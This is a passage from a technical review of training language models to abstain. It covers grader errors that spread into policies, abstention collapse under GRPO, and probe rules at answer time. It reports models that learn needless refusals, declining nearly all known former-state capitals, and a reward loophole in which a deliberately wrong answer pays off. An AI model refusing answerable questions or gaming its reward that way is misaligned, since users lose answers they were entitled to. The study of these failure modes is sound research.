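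Yue and Vance's graders included the answer key, five language models of 8 to 13 billion parameters that judged answers without a key, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge. Yue and Vance also built graders whose errors they placed by hand. The smaller judges gave a probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set the cut-off for accepting it.

One of the hand-built graders accepted all right answers and a fixed 35% of wrong ones, chosen by a scrambling function with no pattern a model could learn. By the end of training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers to the training questions, because the policies had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance.

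Similarly, on training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

Yue and Vance express this for several types of error as the effect on new questions divided by the effect on training questions.

| Error built into or found in the grader | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
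|---|---|
| Accepts a patternless 35% of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of the questions of every type | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Copies one judge's rejections of right answers | 26% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers on eight types of question | 77–87% |

The last two errors are easy to detect from the reply or the question, and they spread the most. Random errors can still change how often a policy abstains, even though the upper rows are close to zero. The table shows how far the answering threshold on PopQA would move if errors were random and occurred at the rates Yue and Vance measured for one judge, Qwen3.5 9B. The strict setting accepts only about 35% of the untrained model's answers.

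| Policy and judge setting | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Threshold by the formula | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, default | 33% | 10% | 30% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, strict | 2% | 47% | 94% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 49% | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strict | 2% | 56% | Above 100% | 61% |

The formula predicts the direction of the change in every row. In the last row it implies that Llama should never answer, because even an answer certain to be right would earn only 0.44 on average, less than the 0.5 for abstaining. But Llama answered 39% of the questions, probably because the judge's rejections were concentrated on certain kinds of question and answering the others still earned more reward than abstaining.

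### Twelve verdicts on capital cities

The clearest example is the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 were about these capitals, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training. The strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It had the relevant knowledge but accepted only answers it scored above 0.98. For example, it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic, which was too low to pass.

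Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day countries, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former capitals and all 65 of the present ones. After training with the strict judge, it abstained on 98% of the former capitals it had known and 1% of the present ones.

To test whether the twelve verdicts had caused this, they built graders that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a more lenient setting, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers and trained Llama three times with each version.

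| Verdicts on the twelve known answers | Abstention on unseen former capitals | Abstention on unseen present-day capitals | Abstention on all new PopQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 5% | 0% | 8% |
| All rejected | 90% | 2% | 6% |

Changing the verdicts on 1.6% of the training questions made Llama abstain on almost every question in one category, while its overall abstention rate fell slightly. The three runs with rejected answers abstained on 79%, 93% and 100% of the category, compared with 0%, 1% and 13% for the other runs, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The average reward, scored with the answer key on a scale of 0 to 100, fell only from 74.1 to 71.4. Someone who checked only overall accuracy and abstention would probably have missed the problem.

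Partial errors could be enough to make the models abstain more often. With a stricter grader, Llama abstained on 31% of the former capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. Qwen abstained on 15%, 41% and 76% in the same three cases.

The policy often took the judge's tendency to an extreme. At the strict setting, a judge based on OLMo 2 rejected 84% of the correct former capitals that Llama gave and 46% of the correct present-day ones. The policy trained with it abstained on 89% of the former capitals and 5% of the present-day ones. At the lenient setting, the same judge rejected 44% of the correct answers about former states, and its policy abstained on only 7%. The reward partly explains this pattern. If the judge accepts fewer than half of the correct answers of a given kind, abstaining earns more than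 answering. That can't be the whole explanation, since rejecting four of the twelve answers was enough to make Llama abstain, and a rule based only on expected reward did not predict the differences between judges.

Adding judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same right answers. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, caused Qwen to abstain on 85% of the former capitals it had known and Llama on 95%. The policies still retained most of these facts, however. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policies trained by the strict judges gave the right capital for 95% of Llama's abstentions and 90% of Qwen's.

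Questions of the form "In what country is X?" were a second category that showed the same loss. In a test on 2,569 new PopQA questions, policies trained by the strict judges abstained on 83% of the country questions that Llama had answered correctly and consistently before training. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections abstained on 42% of them, and policies trained with the answer key abstained on 3%.

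These results seem to contradict those of Egashira and colleagues, whose models learned to avoid a format that the checker wrongly rejected and then did well. The results probably differ because the models here could abstain. A model that must answer can switch to another format, but a model that can abstain will find it easiest to avoid rejection on a kind of question by saying "I don't know". In both studies, errors did the most lasting harm when they followed a pattern that the model could easily exploit or avoid.

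### Whether probe errors would spread

Yue and Vance used language model judges, answer keys, the model's own majority answer and hand-built graders as rewards, but not hidden-state probes. It is therefore an inference that probe errors would spread in the same way.

A linear probe gives similar scores to questions with similar hidden states, and questions of the same kind often have similar hidden states. For instance, the trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probably put nearly all questions about cities on one side of its cut-off. A reward based on this cut-off would teach a policy to treat nearly all such questions alike, whether or not it knew the answers.

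Yue and Vance also found that the untrained model's hidden states could predict the damage. They fitted a linear probe to a judge's verdicts on the training questions and used it to predict which new questions the policy would abstain on after training, with an AUROC of 0.93 over 122 runs. A probe that never saw the judge's verdicts reached 0.90, so most of what made abstention predictable was already in the model before training. A policy can therefore learn a grader's pattern if the pattern follows the policy's hidden states, as a linear probe's errors must at least in part.

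However, a probe fitted to the policy's own right and wrong answers might make errors that follow the policy's uncertainty more closely than an outside judge's errors do. The most similar grader in the experiments was the model's own majority answer among 32 samples. Policies trained on it abstained on only 9% to 11% of the former capitals they had known. An and colleagues, who developed GeoDe, found that their probe's errors were concentrated near its dividing plane, but didn't report whether those errors fell on particular kinds of question.

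Using a probe's score directly as the reward may also do less harm than applying a strict cut-off. An answer that scores 0.96 would then earn 0.96, well above the 0.5 for abstaining, instead of zero. In a related test, Yue and Vance left the judges at their default cut-off and raised the reward for abstaining to 0.85. The policies lost no more of the former capitals than training with the answer key would explain. But the Qwen judge still accepted many wrong answers, and Qwen2.5 answered 33% of new questions wrongly, compared with 16% when the answer key was the grader.

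Researchers could determine whether probe errors spread to the policy by counting the errors on each type of question before training, then checking whether the trained policy abstains on the same types.

1. Fit the probe and score the training questions that the model answers correctly. For each kind of question, count how many the probe would wrongly classify as unknown.
2. Train one group of policies with the probe's verdicts as they are, a second with the same number of errors moved to randomly chosen questions, and a third with the errors corrected for one badly affected kind.
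3. On new questions that the original model answered correctly, measure how often each policy abstains on each kind.

If the first group abstains most on the kinds that the probe misjudged, and the other two don't, the probe's errors have reached the policy. If all three groups abstain on the same kinds, the policy's own uncertainty is the more likely cause. Each run by Yue and Vance took about three hours on one modest graphics processor, so the experiment would take little compute.

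The kinds of question would have to be narrow. In the experiments with judges, questions about capitals had the lowest rejection rate of the ten PopQA types, 18%, because most were about familiar countries. But most of the new capital questions were about little-known places and former states, so the policies abstained on them far more than strictness alone would explain. The count also predicted the order of the losses fairly well for Llama at the strict setting, with a rank correlation of 0.65, but hardly at all at the lenient one (0.14).

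The evidence has other limits. All the questions had short answers, and Yue and Vance ran most conditions only two to six times. They found weaker effects in smaller models. They also considered testing whether policies would learn to refuse harmless requests, but the judges' mistakes on that task did not cluster by category, so they could not use it to test whether such errors spread.

### Collapse into constant abstention

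If a grader wrongly rejects answers of every kind, the policy may stop answering altogether. On Natural Questions, the answer key accepted only close textual matches with short reference answers. It rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged right in a further check, compared with 4% to 13% on the other two datasets. By the earlier formula, this would raise the answering threshold from 50% to about 81%. After training, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and earned slightly less than before (59.8 compared with 61.1). In four of the six Qwen runs, the model ended up replying "I don't know" to every question.

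These four policies lost some of their knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked abstention, the policies were right on only 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model, and nearly half of the attempts to force an answer produced none. GRPO makes it hard for a policy to stop always abstaining, because a group made up entirely of abstentions gives no learning signal.

Collapse can also happen without any grading errors. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, analysed in August 2026 what happens when a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Let the policy answer a question with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training can change, and let q be its chance of being right if it answers. The training signal on v from the reward and the KL penalty together is

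σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · [ (1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀) ]

where v₀ is the starting value and β the weight of the penalty. The part in brackets weighs the average gain from answering against the pull back towards the original model. But the factor in front multiplies both, and it approaches zero as the policy stops answering. Suppose v starts at 4, so that the model answers 98% of the time. At v = 0, the penalty pulls back with a strength of β. At v = −8, where the model answers about three times in 10,000, the pull is about 250 times weaker, although the policy is further from its starting point.

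For a single question with its own v, this does little harm, because the signal still points the right way. But a language model uses the same weights for all questions. If answering loses reward on most questions, training the model to abstain on those can also lower v on the easy ones. Che and colleagues conclude that collapse requires three conditions together: answering everything must lose reward on average, questions must share the mechanism that decides whether to answer, and abstaining must be a reply that training can reinforce. The average reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so the training curve seems to show improvement.

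They tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, restricting its first token to either answering or abstaining. They trained it on a mixture of easy and hard questions that met the first condition. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the losses on hard questions made the model abstain on easy ones. In a single run with Qwen2.5 7B, the probability of answering collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

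The restricted first token makes the set-up somewhat artificial, but *Honesty Is a Race* reports a similar result on school maths problems with a free choice of reply. With a penalty of about 9.4 for a wrong answer, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 90% accuracy, and the model started at 70%. Both runs ended up abstaining on at least 99% of new problems, including every one that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty of about 0.6, the two runs abstained on 1% and 3%.

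Collapse does not always occur. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used the same form of reward on logic puzzles, maths and medical questions, and the models' level of caution varied with the penalty. Wei and colleagues also reduced wrong answers without causing collapse. Che and colleagues point out that Wei's penalty was only 1, and that the training data may not have met the first condition.

A designer can check that condition before training by comparing the average reward for always answering with the reward for always abstaining. In the worked example with 200 known questions, always answering earns 0.2 per question and always abstaining earns 0.5, so the condition holds. Following the probe earns 0.525, so learning when to answer would add little reward over constant abstention. A probe that scores answers too low can create the same condition even when most of the questions are known.

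GRPO's normalisation causes a further problem when answers are rare. Suppose one reply in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions. The answer's advantage is about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. The policy therefore learns to answer whenever it is right more than half the time, although with a penalty of 4.5 it should answer only when it is right at least 82% of the time. Similarly, if a probe's score is the reward and abstaining earns 0.5, a lone answer that scores 0.51 would get the same advantage as one that scores 0.95, so the probe's calibration would have no effect in such groups. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation avoids this problem but does not prevent the collapse.

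Collapse can also affect a probe that reads the model being trained instead of a frozen copy. In a logic task in *Honesty Is a Race*, the model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of rules, and some of the rewards taught it to claim that nearly every statement did. In ten collapsed models, a probe fitted before training still ranked the true cases above the false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original cut-off, it classified 55% to 98% of the false cases as true, matching the models' new claims. A reward based on that cut-off would have rewarded the false claims it was supposed to correct.

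Che and colleagues propose to take abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence C between 0 and 1, and it earns

α · Y + 1 − (Y − C)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system abstains only in use, when C falls below the chosen threshold. The weight α has to be above 1. If it were 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.79 on average by reporting 0.3, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0. With α = 2, honest effort earns 1.39 and the deliberate error still earns 1.

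In three runs with Qwen2.5 1.5B, this reward raised the share of questions the system answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues took the confidence from a linear probe on the question's hidden state and did not test confidence that the model states in words.

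## What training adds over using the probe at answer time

A probe can control abstention without changing the model's weights. The system computes the probe's score for each question and shows "I don't know" when the score falls below a cut-off. Researchers call this selective answering. With a question-level probe, the system can decide before the model writes anything. With an answer-level probe, the model writes an answer and the system withholds it if the score is too low.

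Using the probe at answer time to decide when to decline a question relies on the same signal as training the model on the probe's score, so training is worthwhile only if it adds something more. It might improve the answers, or make the model better than the probe at choosing which questions to decline. A question-level probe can't help improve the answers, since it gives every answer to the same question the same score.

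### A probe fitted to 750 questions

Yue and Vance, whose experiments showed how grading errors reach a trained model, also tested using a probe to decide when to answer. They took the untrained model's hidden states at the last prompt token from layers 16 and 24 and compressed each to 256 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to the 750 training questions to predict whether the model's usual answer was right. Under this rule, the model answers when the predicted probability is at least one half, the break-even point for their rewards.

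The table gives the average reward on new questions, where a right answer earns 100, an abstention 50 and a wrong answer 0. The last row shows what a model would earn if it answered every question it would get right and abstained on the rest.

| | Qwen2.5 7B: PopQA / TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B: PopQA / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65.3 / 63.3 | 80.7 / 78.8 |
| Trained with the answer key | 71.4 / 69.3 | 83.7 / 81.0 |
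| Untrained model with the probe rule | 71.6 / 69.6 | 83.4 / 81.3 |
| Perfect choice of questions | 79.2 / 80.6 | 89.9 / 89.1 |

The rule and the trained models differ by at most 0.3 points. Each closes between a fifth and a half of the gap to a perfect choice.

On the third dataset, NQ-open (a version of Natural Questions), the rule scored four to six points higher than the trained models, probably because the probe had better labels. The trained models' rewards came from the faulty NQ-open answer key, while the probe's labels included corrections from a further check by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models trained with Sonnet as the grader scored about five points higher than those trained with the key, so the two approaches again look about equal when the labels are equally good. The rule also avoided a problem seen in most of the Qwen runs trained with that key, which collapsed into always abstaining.

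### A vote over 32 samples

Yue and Vance compared the trained models with a second rule that needs no labels. The untrained model answers each question 32 times, and the rule abstains on the questions where the fewest samples agree with the model's usual answer. It abstains as often as the trained model does, so the comparison depends on which questions each abstains on and on any answers that training changed.

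Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average, and below it in all six pairings of model and dataset. Models trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with a judge that could see the reference answer scored 1.0 above. The last two differences could be due to chance.

Training changed which questions the models declined. The trained models abstained on 24% to 45% of their confident errors, meaning wrong answers that at least 20 of the 32 samples agreed on, while the vote caught at most 26% of these. But the trained models also withheld more of their confident right answers, which are six times as common as confident errors, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

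Training barely improved the models' answers. Per hundred new questions, models trained with the three best-informed graders corrected 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers but got 1.1 to 1.5 questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. For models rewarded for matching their own majority answer, with no outside information, those figures were 0.8 and 1.1. Relative to that baseline, the graders' information added a net 0.4 to 1.2 correct answers per hundred. One reason the gain is small is that the grader isn't available when the model answers a new question.

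The models trained on their own majority answer also scored only 0.2 points lower on average than those trained with the answer key. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, which scored 3.4 points lower because it gave many of its wrong answers consistently.

A trained model needs only one attempt per question, so it uses much less computing than the vote, which requires sampling 32 answers. It has no such advantage over the probe rule, which also needs only one pass through the model.

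### Getting the withheld answers back

Yue and Vance recovered most of the withheld former capitals by blocking the first token of each refusal and having the model try again, up to five times. They did the same with the other new questions.

Excluding runs that had collapsed into constant abstention, models trained by the three best-informed graders were then within half a point of the untrained model's accuracy over all the new questions. On the questions they had declined, models trained with the answer key were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the untrained model, so more than a fifth of their abstentions were needless. For models trained by the strict Qwen judge, 35% were needless. Training had changed whether these models answered much more than what they would have said, so the result was close to the untrained model with a rule for when to abstain.

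Training changed 8% to 17% of the model's answers to new questions with the KL penalty, and 22% to 94% without it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 38.6%. Withholding answers with a rule outside the model avoids this risk, and anyone who lowers the rule's cut-off can still see the withheld answers.

### Comparing methods at the same abstention rate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, published in October, reached a less simple result. They are a different group from the one that developed R-Tuning. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model Qwen3 8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. For each model trained to abstain, they set the rule's cut-off so that it answered the same share of questions, c, and then compared the share of those answers that were wrong:

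share wrong = r₀/c − A − D · (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the share of all questions that the original model gets wrong when it always answers. A is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A method declines 40 questions, 32 of which the model would have got wrong, so D is 0.8. That leaves 8 errors in 60 answers, an error rate of 13.3%. If training also corrects three answers overall, A is 0.05 and the error rate falls to 8.3%.

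TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, had an average D of 84.3%. Semantic entropy, applied as a rule to the untrained model, reached 84.6%. Simpler rules did worse. Asking the model whether its answer was true reached 74.8%, and using the average probability of its words reached 59.5%. TruthRL's advantage over the best rule therefore came entirely from A, which averaged 5.1 points and was positive in all nine pairings of model and dataset.

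This suggested combining training with the rule. Zhang and colleagues trained the models for accuracy alone, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and then added the rule. The table gives the average share of answers that were wrong, with each column matched to the abstention rate of one trained method. UCPO, a recent reinforcement learning method, adjusts the advantage of abstaining during training.

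| | R-Tuning | TruthRL | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to abstain | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Untrained model, semantic entropy rule | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| Untrained model, probe rule | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy rule | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| Accuracy-trained model, probe rule | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

The probe here is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the answer's last token. On the untrained models, it beat R-Tuning and UCPO but gave 4.5 points more wrong answers than TruthRL and trailed it in eight of the nine pairings. After accuracy training, the probe led TruthRL by an average of 1.5 points across three versions with different rewards for abstaining. Almost all of that lead came from the reasoning model, where the probe was 5.1 points ahead. On the two ordinary chat models, it was 0.3 points behind.

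Training therefore added little skill in choosing when to abstain in either study, but the studies differ on how much it improved the answers. Zhang and colleagues' A of 5.1 points amounts to about three more right answers per hundred questions, while Yue and Vance found almost no net change from training with the answer key. Zhang and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 questions instead of 750, used a KL penalty 200 times weaker, and had the models reason before answering, any of which could explain the difference. The improvement came from rewards based on reference answers, so a question-level probe could not supply it.

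### A learned habit or an adjustable cut-off

Training builds caution into the model's weights, so the model needs no extra code or access to hidden states at answer time. This matters if the developer releases the model for others to run. A trained model can also abstain in its own words, for example by saying which part of a question it can answer. A rule that uses the probe at answer time usually shows a fixed sentence, although the system could ask the model to write the refusal.

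The rule's main advantage is control over how confident the model must be to answer. A medical service might want answers only above 85% confidence, while a quiz app might accept 50%. With a calibrated probe, one model can serve both. Training offers no equally reliable way to set this threshold. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine pairings. In a wider test on Qwen2.5, the model answered almost everything when an abstention earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. The abstention rate jumped at −0.9, and raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference.

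GRPO's normalisation, which can cancel the size of a reward, may explain part of this. But when Yue and Vance removed that step and raised the reward for abstaining from 0.5 to 0.85, the abstention rate of models trained with the answer key stayed at 38% for Qwen and rose only from 10% to 15% for Llama.

When a model already abstains on some questions, a rule added at answer time can withhold more of its answers but cannot supply answers to the questions it declines.

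Training can also exaggerate the judge's verdicts, as it did with the former capitals, while a filter applies each verdict unchanged. Under the strictest judges, Llama abstained on 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its own judge accepted. A filter using the same judge would have let those answers through. However, it would have blocked more present-day capitals than the trained model did, so it isn't better on every kind of question.

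If the model changes, a designer can refit the probe on a few hundred labelled questions. Refitting is important after accuracy training, which often weakened the model's own signs of confidence. Semantic entropy became much worse at ranking Llama's answers on two of the datasets, while the refitted probe stayed fairly stable.

Another way to adjust abstention without training is to change the hidden states directly. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, averaged Qwen3 4B's hidden states separately over questions it should decline and matching questions it should answer. Adding the difference between the averages in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Adding it also caused more needless abstentions, because the method makes the same change for every question. The method adjusts how cautious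 a model is overall, but a probe would still be needed to identify which questions to decline.

### Long answers, reasoning and large models

The direct comparisons cover short factual answers from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For long texts, the closest evidence comes from Prasad and colleagues, who found that training nearly doubled the reduction in unsupported claims that the same probes achieved with the untrained model. But they trained the model to correct and retract claims, which is harder than deciding whether to answer.

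*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) adds a second test on reasoning models, after the one on Qwen3 8B, using questions that leave out a necessary fact. Its GRPO reward gives points for a right answer or a right abstention and subtracts points for reasoning that continues after the model has identified that the fact is missing. On a model with 4 billion parameters, this training gave an abstention accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 79.2% for a method that uses a probe at answer time. The trained model abstained needlessly on 18.4% of answerable questions, compared with 33.3% for the probe method. Training was clearly better in this case, but detecting a missing number in a problem is a different skill from recognising that a fact is missing from memory.

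Only the answer-time rule has been tried on a large model. Obeso and colleagues scored each token that Llama 3.3 70B wrote in reply to SimpleQA questions, and replaced the reply with an abstention when any token's score passed a threshold. Without this monitor, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised that share, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They didn't compare the monitor with a model trained to abstain, so it isn't known whether training would have lost fewer.

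For short questions, there is also no comparison, even on small models, between a model trained on a probe's score and the untrained model using the same probe at the same abstention rate. Yue and Vance, and Zhang and colleagues, instead compared probe rules with models trained on answer keys or judges' verdicts.
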